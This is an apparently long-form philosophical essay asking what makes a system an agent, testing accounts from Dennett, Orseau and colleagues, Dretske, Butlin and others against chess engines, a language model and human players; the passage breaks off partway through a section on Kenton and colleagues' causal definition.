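# What makes something an agent: goal-directed action, autonomy and open-ended environments, tested on chess programs and human players

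## What an agent is, and why chess is a good test

In philosophy, an agent is a being with the capacity to act, and agency is that capacity or its exercise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* opens with roughly this definition. Few people would dispute it, because it doesn't specify what the capacity consists of, and that is where philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree. On one account a bacterium can act and a robot can't, while on another only creatures with a language can.

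Agency is hard to define partly because the word "agent" has both a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, an agent is anything that causes a change. Ferrero, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, uses the examples of the sun causing sunburn and vinegar curdling milk to show why "making things happen" is too wide a definition. In this sense a chess computer is an agent, and so is the table under it. The narrow sense, which is the one that needs explaining, includes a dog that chases a ball but excludes the ball, although the ball also moves, hits things and knocks them over.

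The same distinction applies to the movements of a single agent. If you raise your hand to greet someone, you have done something. If a researcher holds a magnetic coil to your head and the pulse makes your hand go up, the movement has happened to you, even if your hand follows exactly the same path. The standard conception in philosophy attributes the difference to intention. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, uses this pair to separate two questions that are easily confused: whether a behaviour is an action, and whether the system that produced it is an agent. Nobody doubts that healthy adults are agents, so philosophers have spent nearly all their effort on the first question. For a machine, we have to answer the second question first. We can tell a chess program's normal output from a move caused by a faulty circuit, but that doesn't show the program is an agent, because we can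 also tell a working clock from a jammed one without the clock being an agent.

Computer scientists have mostly skipped this question. Wong notes that in the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig assume that artificial systems are agents and do not defend the assumption.

### Two theses

The first thesis is that goal-directed action is enough for agency. Behaviour is goal-directed when it tends towards a certain state from many starting points and despite disturbances. A goal-directed creature tries to get round obstacles and stops once it has reached the goal. Ferrero thinks some purposiveness of this sort is necessary for agency. On the first thesis it is also sufficient, so anything that acts towards a goal is an agent, even without a body, a language or a life to lose.

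If "action" already means "what agents do", the thesis is trivially true. It is worth testing only if we can first identify goal-directed behaviour without assuming anything about who or what is behaving, and then conclude from that behaviour that there is an agent.

The second thesis adds a condition: an agent must also be in an open-ended environment. A closed environment is one where rules that someone could write down in advance fix all the possible states, moves and outcomes. An open-ended environment is any other, though the phrase has several senses that turn out to differ when examined closely. Explicit statements of the thesis are rare. The clearest is in Foster (2026), *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, which uses "agency" for persistent, goal-directed computation that works out its courses of action as it goes, under limited resources, "in an incompletely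 specified environment that includes humans". Foster is proposing a unit for organising software, comparable to the process or the file, and is not trying to say what people and bacteria have in common. The definition therefore covers one family of systems, and making it a condition on every agent needs a separate argument.

The claim that an agent must have an open-ended environment can mean three things. It might mean that any agency at all requires such an environment, in which case one clear example of an agent in a closed world would refute it. It might mean that only one kind of agency requires it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made a similar claim about a different condition in 1971, when he argued that persons differ from other agents in caring about which of their own desires move them. On his view, a dog that doesn't care about this is still an agent, but not a person. Or the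 claim might mean that a being has more agency the more open-ended its environment is, with no threshold. A counterexample to the first version wouldn't refute the other two.

We can easily mistake a condition on one kind of agent for a condition on all agents, especially when the kind is our own. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers have tended to take human intentional action as their paradigm, and that this makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency.

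Chess is a useful test because the two theses can lead to opposite conclusions about the same program. If a chess program's play is goal-directed, the program is an agent under the first thesis, but if its whole environment is the board, it is not an agent under the strongest form of the second. Weak play cannot explain the disagreement, since the best programs have been stronger than any human for many years. Human players are a natural comparison because they play the same game under the same rules, and almost nobody doubts that they are agents. But the comparison is not a clean experiment, because a person differs from a program in having a body, a history, reasons and a world beyond the board, all at once. Comparing several programs helps a little, because only some of them learn and only some look ahead.

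### The game

In chess, two players take turns moving on a board of 64 squares, each starting with sixteen pieces. A player wins by checkmate, attacking the enemy king so that no legal move can save it. Games can also end in a draw, for instance when the same position occurs three times. Both players see the whole board, and there are no dice.

The rules therefore settle in advance everything that can happen in a game. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) uses a list of the 1,968 moves that a standard computer notation can express. The game is closed but still very large, with about 10<sup>47</sup> positions according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on machine learning in games. A typical position offers roughly 30 legal moves, so two moves by each side already give around 810,000 sequences. No human or machine can follow every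 line to the end of the game, and the interesting differences between players lie in how they choose moves without doing so.

### Four programs

IBM built Deep Blue, the classic hand-built chess engine, in the 1990s. In May 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5–2.5 over six games, after losing to him 4–2 the year before. Like most engines of its time, it combined a search through possible continuations with a formula for scoring the positions where the search stopped.

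The search, called minimax, is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose White is considering two moves. After the first, Black has replies that lead to positions worth 0 and +1 to White. After the second, Black's replies lead to −2 and +3. Black will choose whatever is worst for White, so the first move is worth 0 and the second −2. White should therefore play the first, even though one reply to the second leads to +3. A refinement called alpha-beta pruning saves work. Once the program has found that the first move is worth 0 and that one reply to the second leads to −2, it can reject the second move without examining the other reply.

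Deep Blue did this with 480 purpose-made chess chips controlled by 30 ordinary processors, as its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, describe in *Deep Blue* (2001). It averaged 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of the 1997 match. In three minutes it searched every line to a depth of about twelve single moves, six by each side, and went deeper where one player was forcing the other's replies.

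To score a position, the chips recognised about 8,000 patterns, from a particular piece on a particular square to intricate facts about the safety of the king, and the evaluation added up the values of the patterns present. The team designed and tuned most of these by hand, using automatic tools in two places. Grandmasters also prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions, and the machine could consult a database of 700,000 grandmaster games. The engineers did nearly all the learning between the two matches, adding new patterns after the 1996 defeat, some of them to address particular weaknesses that Kasparov had exposed.

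*AlphaZero* is an engine that learns by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind gave it the rules of chess but no other knowledge of the game (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). Instead of hand-made patterns, it uses a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The network takes in a position *s* and outputs a probability for each possible move, **p**, and an estimate of the final result, *v*, where a loss is −1, a draw 0 and a win +1.

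To choose a move, AlphaZero runs many simulated continuations from the current position. At each step a simulation favours moves that earlier simulations have seldom tried, that the network rates as probable, and that have so far led to good positions. The number of visits each move collects then yields a new set of probabilities, **π**, which is usually better than the network's first guess because some looking ahead has gone into it. AlphaZero picks its move from **π**, for both sides, until the game ends with a result *z*. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the quantity

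*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖².

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong winner. The second is large when its initial move predictions differ from the search results, and the third penalizes extreme parameter values. The improved network then plays the next games, and the process repeats. Training starts from random play, and the only outside feedback is the result of each game under the rules.

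AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then a leading hand-built engine, after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised processors generating games. In a 100-game match at a minute a move, the fully trained AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero also mastered Go and shogi (Japanese chess), using the same method with a separately trained network for each game.

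The imitation network chooses moves without searching through possible continuations. Ruoss and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates. Stockfish gives its scores in hundredths of a pawn, and a standard formula converts them into percentages, so that an advantage of one pawn becomes about 59 per cent. The team then trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict these percentages from the position and the move. During play, a short routine runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest prediction. The network plays no games during training.

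The model reached a blitz (fast chess) rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs on the same site. These are Elo ratings, where a lead of 200 points means an expected score of about three quarters. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the gap, including that the two groups of players seldom meet, so their ratings may not be comparable, and that the model's occasional tactical mistakes do more damage against programs. Memorising positions cannot explain the model's strength, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. The same team also tested a version of AlphaZero, which shows how much search helps. Its value network scored 1992 in their tournament without search, while the full program scored 2470 with 400 simulations per move.

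The imitation network takes only the current position as input and has no record of its earlier moves, a weakness that matters when discussing whether it has goals. When it is winning easily, several moves may all get the top score, so it can switch from one winning plan to another between turns and occasionally fail to win. In one game, a smaller version of the network chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three because both counted as certain wins. The team had Stockfish take over in such positions, so those ratings were earned partly by a different kind of engine. They also had to add a check for repeated positions, because the network cannot detect repetition from the board alone.

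The fourth player is a general language model, a neural network that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. It was not made for chess, but when it is given the moves of a game so far in ordinary chess notation, the text it predicts can serve as its next move. Nobody has programmed the rules into it, so nothing in the model itself blocks an illegal move. In an early example, *The Chess Transformer* (2020) took GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, and trained it further on written game records. The model then produced plausible moves. By 2024 a model without this extra training could play a respectable game. Ruoss and colleagues measured GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating at 1755 against programs on Lichess, and it solved 66.5 per cent of their chess puzzles, compared with 95.4 per cent for the imitation network. Both language models are now outdated,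 and their scores don't show how well a current one would play.

With current systems, asking a language model to play chess can also mean different things. A bare model takes in a prompt and returns a response. Foster describes how developers now embed such models in a loop with memory and tools, and a system of that sort could run a chess engine and pass on its move. Even the bare model can take input about anything, not just chess positions, which distinguishes it from the other three programs and bears on the second thesis.

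The strongest engines of 2026 mix these four types. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) sorts engines in a similar way, placing Stockfish under classical search, and AlphaZero and its open-source successor, Leela Chess Zero, under self-play. But Stockfish stopped relying on hand-made scores alone long ago. The Stockfish team trained the network in version 19 on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a Leela network, so its classical search now uses evaluations learned indirectly from self-play. The build log in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates that version to 5 September 2026. Version 19 gains up to 44 Elo points on version 18, which the Stockfish team already described as stronger than any human even on old hardware. Version 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second on the best machines. Stockfish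 also holds the main engine title, its twelfth in a row according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

### The person at the board

A human player considers a tiny fraction of the positions that any of these engines examines, and is guided by much more than the position on the board. In August 2026 Magnus Carlsen won the chess event at the Esports World Cup in Paris, beating the 19-year-old Denis Lazavik in the final. According to Carlsen's account in Sportal.bg's Bulgarian report *Как Карлсен защити титлата си и защо Накамура чака 20 минути*, he had gone through Lazavik's games the day before and talked to his coach. He had decided that another grandmaster's approach to the same opponent was not quite right, and that Lazavik was vulnerable in rook endings. The first game was decided in such an ending, after Lazavik had defended precisely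 for 79 moves. Carlsen had also changed his own style. He told reporters that he had played Lazavik more riskily online and "been punished for that", according to Arab News' *Team Liquid’s Magnus Carlsen claims back-to-back chess titles at Esports World Cup* (2026). The winner's prize was $250,000. People can also stop playing. In the match for third place, Alireza Firouzja lost by forfeit when he did not come out for the next game after technical trouble had interrupted the previous one. Carlsen forfeited a game at another event, in Budapest, then returned for the tiebreak and won it, according to Arab News' *Firouzja wins Total Chess World Championship Tour Pilot in Budapest*.

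## Goals read off from behaviour

Carlsen could tell reporters what he had been trying to do against Lazavik, but Stockfish can't, so anyone who thinks it has a goal must find the goal some other way. On the least demanding proposal, a system has a goal if assuming the goal helps us predict its behaviour, whatever goes on inside it. The best-known version comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who introduced it using the example of a chess computer in *Intentional Systems* (1971).

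### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Suppose you are playing against a computer and want to know its next move. Dennett describes three strategies, which he calls stances.

In the physical stance, you rely on the laws of nature. You would trace the electrical effects of your move through the machine until it printed a reply. This would work in principle but take an impractical amount of effort. The stance is most useful when something goes wrong, because you can predict from physics, but not from the program, that an unplugged computer won't answer.

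In the design stance you ignore the circuits and predict what the machine will do by following the program's instructions step by step. Your prediction will be right as long as the machine works as designed. People do this with alarm clocks when they expect the bell at the hour set on the dial without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives the clock.

In the intentional stance, you work out the best move for a player who wants to win, knows the rules and can see the board, and you expect the machine to make that move. "Intentional" here describes any state that is about something, such as a belief or a desire, and not just acting on purpose. The prediction also assumes that the machine is designed well enough to do roughly what it should, given its goal and its information.

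Dennett thought that the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the instructions, so an opponent's best hope of predicting their moves was the intentional stance. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he estimates that the stance can usually rule out ninety per cent of the legal moves, still leaving about three in a typical position with 30. A weak player may not be able to narrow down Stockfish's moves that far, but can still predict from its goal alone that it will win.

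The stances are compatible. Dennett points out that the same person can take the intentional stance as the computer's opponent, the design stance when improving the program and the physical stance when repairing the machine. The 1971 paper sets aside whether the computer *really* wants to win. Its definition requires only that ascribing beliefs and desires works, and calling them "belief-analogues" would not change any prediction. *True Believers* (1981) goes further and argues that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably, and in quantity, is a believer in the fullest sense. This stronger claim is the one that matters for agency, because it treats a chess program's beliefs and desires as facts about the program rather than just a useful way of talking about it.

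### The queen that comes out early

Dennett's favourite example is a chess program with a goal that nobody programmed. The designer of a rival program complained, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. But nothing in the program amounted to "I should get my queen out early", and the habit emerged from routines that did other things.

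The philosopher Robert Cummins, who quotes the passage in *Inexplicit Information* (1986), describes two ways this could happen. Suppose the program considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only when no other move scores well enough. This should delay bringing the queen out. But if the scoring rewards aggression, the program will reject most opening moves as too modest and reach the queen much too soon. Alternatively, the program might have a poor plan for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect its knights, in which case Cummins remarks that bringing the queen out is the *opponent's* goal.

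Cummins also imagines a program that does contain the instruction to deploy the queen early, and denies that even this program believes it should do so. The program can reason from its representation of where the pieces stand, but it merely executes the instruction, as a rubber band stretches when you pull it. Cummins holds that a belief must be available as a premise in reasoning and open to correction by evidence.

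A goal may require less than a belief, so this example doesn't prove Dennett wrong. But "it brings its queen out early" predicts the same moves as "it thinks it should bring its queen out early", and only the second sounds like a goal. We could tell them apart by blocking the queen's usual route and seeing whether the program clears another. If it does, the behaviour is goal-directed, because it persists despite the disturbance. If the queen stays where it is, the program only had a habit, and neither of Cummins's mechanisms gives us much reason to expect more than that.

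### The engine and the calculator

The philosopher Leonard Dung builds this requirement into the definition. *Understanding Artificial Agency* treats goal-directedness as one of five dimensions of agency, and counts a system as minimally goal-directed when it aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and seeks to maintain them when something disturbs them. A system "aims" or "seeks" in this sense when attributing the goal to it helps us predict, understand or control it, even if it has no inner experience or deep cognitive state. A table has no goals because it doesn't move, but bacteria qualify because they reliably avoid harmful stimuli. A chess engine also qualifies, since we can sometimes understand its play better by crediting it with a goal such as capturing the opponent's queen.

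Dung also excludes the pocket calculator, arguing that there is no state it continually seeks out or maintains, so attributing to it the goal of calculating correctly adds nothing to our predictions. The point about states is more convincing than the one about prediction. If you know that seven times five is 35 and assume that the calculator is "trying" to be right, you can predict its display without knowing anything about its circuits, so prediction alone would not exclude the calculator. Dennett uses the same method to predict that more than nine hundred out of a thousand American mathematicians would answer 35.

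A calculator is not goal-directed in Dung's sense because each sum is finished once the answer appears. If you clear the display, the calculator does nothing to bring the answer back. A chess engine's moves, by contrast, help determine the positions it will face later, while its opponent works against it. An engine that reaches checkmate from thousands of different positions despite this opposition is goal-directed in Dung's sense, even though, like the calculator, it only turns an input into an output each time.

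Dung adds that these goals consist in objective patterns of behaviour, which we can see by taking the intentional stance, and so do not exist only relative to an interpreter.

### Agents against devices

The computer scientists Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg and the cognitive scientist Simon McGregor McGill turned the choice between stances into a calculation. *Agents and Devices* (2018) compares two ways of describing a system. A device description is a rule that leads from inputs to outputs. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually, though not always, does whatever best achieves it. An observer starts by giving each type of description a probability of one half, and then works out how likely the observed behaviour would be under each. By Bayes' rule,

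*P*(agent | behaviour) = *M*<sub>agent</sub> / (*M*<sub>agent</sub> + *M*<sub>device</sub>).

Here *M*<sub>agent</sub> is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the goals the observer considers, and *M*<sub>device</sub> is the same average over all the rules. Both averages weight each goal or rule by its prior.

Suppose a program faces three positions, and in each it can check with its rook, push a pawn or move its king. The agent hypothesis is that it is trying to win, so it plays the best move with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The device hypothesis is that it tends to push pawns, so it pushes the pawn with probability 0.8 and plays each of the other moves with probability 0.1. The program plays the best move in all three positions.

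| Position | Best move, which the program plays | Probability if it is trying to win | Probability if it likes to push pawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rook check | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Pawn push | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | King move | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| All three | | 0.512 | 0.008 |

The probability that the program is an agent is 0.512 / 0.520, or about 98 per cent. The second position does not change this probability, because both hypotheses predicted the pawn move.

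Suppose the observer considers another device, a list of the right replies to these three positions. It fits the moves as well as the agent hypothesis does, so it also scores 0.512. Because the list is a longer rule, written to fit these positions, the observer gives it only a tenth of the weight on the device side. The device average rises to 0.9 × 0.008 + 0.1 × 0.512 = 0.0584, and the probability of an agent falls to about 90 per cent. A fourth position would help to distinguish the list from an agent, because the list has no entry for it.

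Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. The possible devices reacted only to what was directly ahead and to the triangle's last move, which still allows more than 10<sup>14</sup> different rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by over 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured an agent by more than 900 to one. They still favoured an agent, by nearly 100,000 to one, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough.

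One trajectory shows how much the result depends on the hypotheses the observer brings. The triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to another. If agents had to keep the same goal throughout, a device explained this path better. Once the team allowed agents to change goals occasionally, an agent explained the same path much better. Neither description explained random movement well, and it came out as 92 per cent device only because the method has no third option.

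### The stone and the thermostat

Orseau and colleagues also discuss a falling stone. Newton's laws directly predict its path. If we instead said that the stone wants to reach the ground, we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola and not some other path, so assuming a goal doesn't help. A stone that lands on a ledge also stays there instead of moving round it to reach the ground.

The thermostat is a closer case. We can describe it as a device ("if the room is too cold, start heating") or as an agent ("keep the room near the chosen temperature"), and Orseau and colleagues observe that the two descriptions are about equally simple. The thermostat also seems to satisfy Dung's definition, because together with its boiler it restores the temperature after someone opens a window. In *True Believers* Dennett includes it too, and mentions an electrician who protected a water pump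 by reasoning that lightning always "wants" to find the best way to the ground. Many people would say that a test for goals has failed if lightning passes it.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, a sympathetic critic of Dennett, proposed a stricter rule that he calls the unity condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993). It allows us to ascribe a goal to an animal only if the goal unites behaviour that would otherwise look unrelated. A sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water does not qualify, because one stimulus produces one movement and saying that the creature wants food adds nothing. An animal does qualify if it responds to many different sights and smells in many different ways, and all these responses have in common is that each is likely to get it food.

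The thermostat fails Bennett's condition because a single trigger, a temperature below the setting, accounts for everything it does. Chess engines pass easily, because the positions in which an engine can win a queen may have no arrangement of pieces in common, and the winning move may be a knight fork in one and a quiet pawn push in another. Having a goal is a matter of degree under this condition, but some things, such as lightning, have no goals at all.

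### Agency and the observer's ignorance

Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective because it depends on what the observer already knows. This invites the more serious objection that if we ascribe goals to whatever we can't predict in other ways, calling something an agent may only describe our own ignorance. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), an Alignment Forum post by jbkjr, accepts part of this. It argues that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, though there is a fact about how well the intentional stance models it for a given observer. In the comments, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah adds that programmers are probably less inclined than other people to treat a laptop as a person, because they know how it works.

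A thought experiment reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* takes the complaint to its extreme. It imagines Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict the closing figure of the Dow Jones index days ahead by following subatomic particles, without treating brokers as wanting anything. If goals exist only for observers who need them to make predictions, then from the Martians' point of view we have none. Chess players can already get close to the Martians' position by running a second copy of Stockfish under identical conditions, which lets them predict the first copy's moves without thinking about winning. It would be odd if being predictable in this way meant that the first copy had no goal.

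Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real, and *Real Patterns* explains what "real" means here. You can always transmit a picture made of 900 black and white dots by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. Dennett calls this list the bit map. If the dots form black and white bars with a few errors, you can send a shorter message, such as "ten black, then ten white, and so on, with these exceptions". A pattern exists in the data if some description is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Observers differ in which of these patterns they notice.

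Dennett then applies this to a chess player in a world with no hidden facts. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either on or off, and one simple rule about neighbouring cells determines every change. Mathematicians have shown that a configuration of around 10<sup>13</sup> cells could work as a general-purpose computer, so it could run a chess program. Someone who knows the rule can predict every cell perfectly by calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, but someone who realises that the cells are playing chess can work out the likely next move in their head. The intentional stance picks up a regularity that the cell-by-cell calculation contains but doesn't reveal, even to someone who knows all the physics. The second copy of Stockfish has the same limitation as that calculation, since it gives the next move without showing what that move has in common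 with many others.

This answers the charge of ignorance fairly well. But it also means, as Dennett openly accepts, that two observers may find different patterns in the same behaviour, each tolerating different errors, and that there may be no further fact about which is correct. The imitation network that Ruoss and colleagues trained is a small example. "It is trying to checkmate" and "it picks the move with the highest estimated chance of winning" predict much the same moves while the game is close. The predictions differ when the network is winning easily, because it may then switch aimlessly between several moves that all count as certain wins. The second description predicts better here, and we know to prefer it partly because we know how the network chooses.

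Shah also objects that even if a goal predicts a system's behaviour well in familiar situations, that doesn't explain why it should do so in new ones. jbkjr replies that we can require the goal to predict behaviour in new situations too, but concedes that finding such a goal will take assumptions about the system's inner workings.

### A table of good moves

The hardest case for this approach is a machine that plays chess from a lookup table. The table would list every chess position with a good move beside it, and the machine would find the current position and play that move. It wouldn't search, evaluate or compare anything. Chess has far too many positions for anyone to build the complete table, but Deep Blue's opening book worked similarly on a small scale.

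By Dennett's standard the complete table contains a real pattern, because it can be described far more briefly than by its bit map, which is the table itself. A few pages of program could state the rules of chess and search every line to the end. The program would take impossibly long to run, but Dennett requires only that the shorter description exist. If the moves in the table are good but not perfect, we can add a list of exceptions to the program. The table also meets the unity condition, since its replies all tend to win. Orseau and colleagues reach a similar verdict on a real system, the policy network of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. The network plays at a high level even without search, and "it wants to win" is a much simpler description than its long list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

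The size of a table affects whether it can be said to pursue a goal. Attributing a goal to a table with three entries, like the list in the illustration, doesn't help to describe it, because the list is already short. A larger table that covers only the usual openings fails as soon as an opponent plays something unusual. Only a table that can respond to almost anything behaves as if it were pursuing a win, and on this view, pursuing a win is just behaving that way.

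Many people will still think that the goal belongs to whoever filled in the table. Cummins makes the same point about the queen instruction, which is evidence of what the programmer believed but not of what the program represents. In the discussion of jbkjr's post, Chris Leong gives the example of a metal ball that seems to move with a purpose because a magnet controls it. The ball's path may fit a goal perfectly, but the ball is not an agent on its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of the standard theory of action would agree that behaviour isn't enough, and would ascribe mental states only to something with the right internal states, representing the right things. The table's moves can't settle this dispute, because they could be identical to those of an engine that searches.

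## Goals that depend on learning and causal structure

If a lookup table and a searching engine always make the same moves, anyone who calls only one of them an agent must base the distinction on something other than the moves. That could be how each system came to behave as it does, or what it would do if its moves had different effects.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows why a system's actual behaviour may not be enough to identify it as an agent. Its example is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock is ideal for stopping the water, but only by accident, and it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues argue that the method of Orseau and colleagues could mistake such a rock for an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does.

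### Dretske's three conditions

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that an action is behaviour governed by thought, and that behaviour comes under the control of thought through learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the three conditions that an output of type B must meet to be an action:

1. Some internal state R of the system correlates with a feature E of its environment.
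2. The system learns to produce B when it is in state R.
3. It learns this partly because R correlates with E.

Anything that performs actions in this sense is an agent.

Take a bird whose visual system enters a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view. While exploring, it pecks at a red pellet, finds that it tastes good, and gradually learns to pick out the red ones. The visual state now causes pecking, and it came to do so only because it correlated with red pellets, so the third condition holds. If the state had correlated with gravel, pecking would not have been rewarded. Dretske concludes that the bird pecks because of what its state indicates, and he is willing to say that it believes there is a red pellet in front of it.

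The learning condition excludes some awkward cases. A thermostat has an internal state that correlates with cold and switches on the heating, but the manufacturer made that connection. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, must have some state that correlates with the season, but it hasn't learned anything. Most of Deep Blue also fails the condition, because engineers supplied nearly all the patterns that guided its moves.

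### The image classifier

Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His example is AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, the network receives an image and assigns a probability to each category, then receives the correct label and adjusts its parameters. Eventually some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas and causes it to output "panda". Training preserves the link between this pattern and the output because the pattern correlates with pandas, so AlexNet meets all three conditions. But it doesn't seem to pursue any goal. It does have a function, which it can perform well or badly, but hearts also have functions and aren't agents.

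This won't persuade someone who is happy to call AlexNet a very simple agent. Butlin's more useful contribution is to identify what AlexNet lacks because of how it learned. In supervised learning, the feedback specifies the correct output for each input, and the outputs don't affect later inputs. If AlexNet labels a panda as a bear, that doesn't change which picture it sees next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback consists of a numerical reward and a new situation, which depends partly on what the system just did. This feedback doesn't specify the best output. To do well, the system has to learn how to reach situations where rewards are available later.

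Butlin therefore proposes what he calls the instrumental view. An entity is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. At least some of its outputs depend selectively on its inputs, and they do so because of a process that involves learning.
2. This process is sensitive to instrumental value. That is, information about how outputs change later inputs influences the process, and the process functions to promote a specific form of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

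### How a sacrifice gets its value

Butlin explains this sensitivity using Q-learning, a common method of reinforcement learning. DeepMind used a version of it in 2015 to train a system that played Atari video games at human level from the screen and the score. The system keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total reward it can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it calculates the error

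*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

and moves the old estimate some way in that direction. *R* is the reward it has just received, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for slightly less. The first two terms together are a better-informed estimate of what the action was worth, so a positive error means that the action turned out better than expected.

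Suppose a chess program receives −3 for losing a knight, +1 for winning a pawn and +10 for checkmate. In one position it can either take a pawn, which leads to nothing further, or sacrifice its knight. The sacrifice forces the enemy king into the open, where the program can checkmate it on the next move. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the program changes each estimate by half the error.

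In the first game, the error for the sacrifice is −3 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = −3, so its estimate falls to −1.5. The program then gives checkmate. No later reward can follow, so the error is 10 − 0 = 10 and the estimate for that move rises to 5. In the second game, the sacrifice leads to a position where the checkmating move now has an estimate of 5. The error for the sacrifice is therefore −3 + 0.9 × 5 − (−1.5) = 3, and its estimate rises to 0.

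| Game | Error for the sacrifice | New estimate for the sacrifice | Error for the checkmate | New estimate for the checkmate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −1.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 1.875 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.375 | 1.25 | 9.375 |

Taking the pawn is never worth more than 1, so after the third game the program prefers the sacrifice, whose estimate eventually approaches −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6. To learn this, the program must sometimes try moves that it currently rates as worse. Otherwise it would have given up on the sacrifice after one game. The sacrifice loses three points every time, and its estimate rises only because the program learns the value of the position that follows. A supervised program could learn to prefer the same move, but only from training data in which the move was already marked as good.

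### Which chess programs qualify

Butlin doesn't discuss chess in this paper, but he assesses several kinds of system that resemble chess programs. The last column of the table applies his account to chess and includes MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which learned its own model of how the game works instead of searching with rules its designers supplied.

| Butlin's case | Butlin's verdict | Closest chess program |
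|---|---|---|
| A planner whose programmer supplies the model | Not an agent, because it doesn't learn | A minimax program with hand-made scores |
| A system that learns a model and plans with it | Agent | MuZero |
| A system that learns from the total reward following each action | Agent | AlphaZero, in part |
| A network that learns by supervision to copy an agent | Not an agent | The imitation network |
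| A language model that has learned only to predict text | Not an agent | GPT-2 after training on game records |

AlphaZero is harder to classify as an agent than MuZero because DeepMind gave it the rules, which makes it partly a planner. Its whole training could even be described as one long calculation from those rules. But AlphaZero had to learn which positions were good from the results of games in which its own moves helped determine the positions it met next. This resembles Monte Carlo control, in which a system plays through many complete episodes, records the total reward that followed each action, and then favours the actions with the best averages. Butlin counts Monte Carlo control as enough for agency, even though the system need not represent which situation an action leads to. On his account, AlphaZero is therefore plausibly an agent, and MuZero is a clearer case.

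Butlin's example of a system that learns a model is R-Max, an algorithm that stores its model in lookup tables. One table records which situation each action leads to, and another records the reward in each situation. R-Max fills in the tables by exploring, then looks a fixed number of steps ahead for the most rewarding sequence of actions. A system that uses tables can therefore still be an agent, provided it acquired the entries through the right kind of learning.

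The imitation network does not qualify as an agent, even if it plays exactly the same moves as one. The Stockfish estimates it learned from contain much information about where moves lead, but during training its own outputs never affected the next position, and it only had to match the estimates. Butlin says that talk of instrumental value for such a mimic just redescribes the function it has learned to approximate.

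Stockfish 19 is a hard case for this account. Its search is sensitive to where moves lead, but it uses rules that the programmers supplied and doesn't learn. Its network did learn, through supervised training on Leela's scores, but that training wasn't sensitive to where moves lead. Butlin sometimes writes that the process can consist of learning or reasoning, so the search and the training together might be enough to give Stockfish a goal. But he also insists that the learning itself must be sensitive to instrumental value, in which case Stockfish has no goal and Leela probably does. That difference is hard to accept, because both engines search for ways to win.

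The verdict on language models applies to those trained only to predict the next word. When such a model writes a long text, each word becomes part of its next input, but it has not been trained to exploit this. The verdict does not settle the case of models that developers train further by reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT using people's judgements of its responses.

### Changing the rules

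Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy, its rule for choosing actions in each situation, if its actions had different effects on the world. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas a rock would stay as it is.

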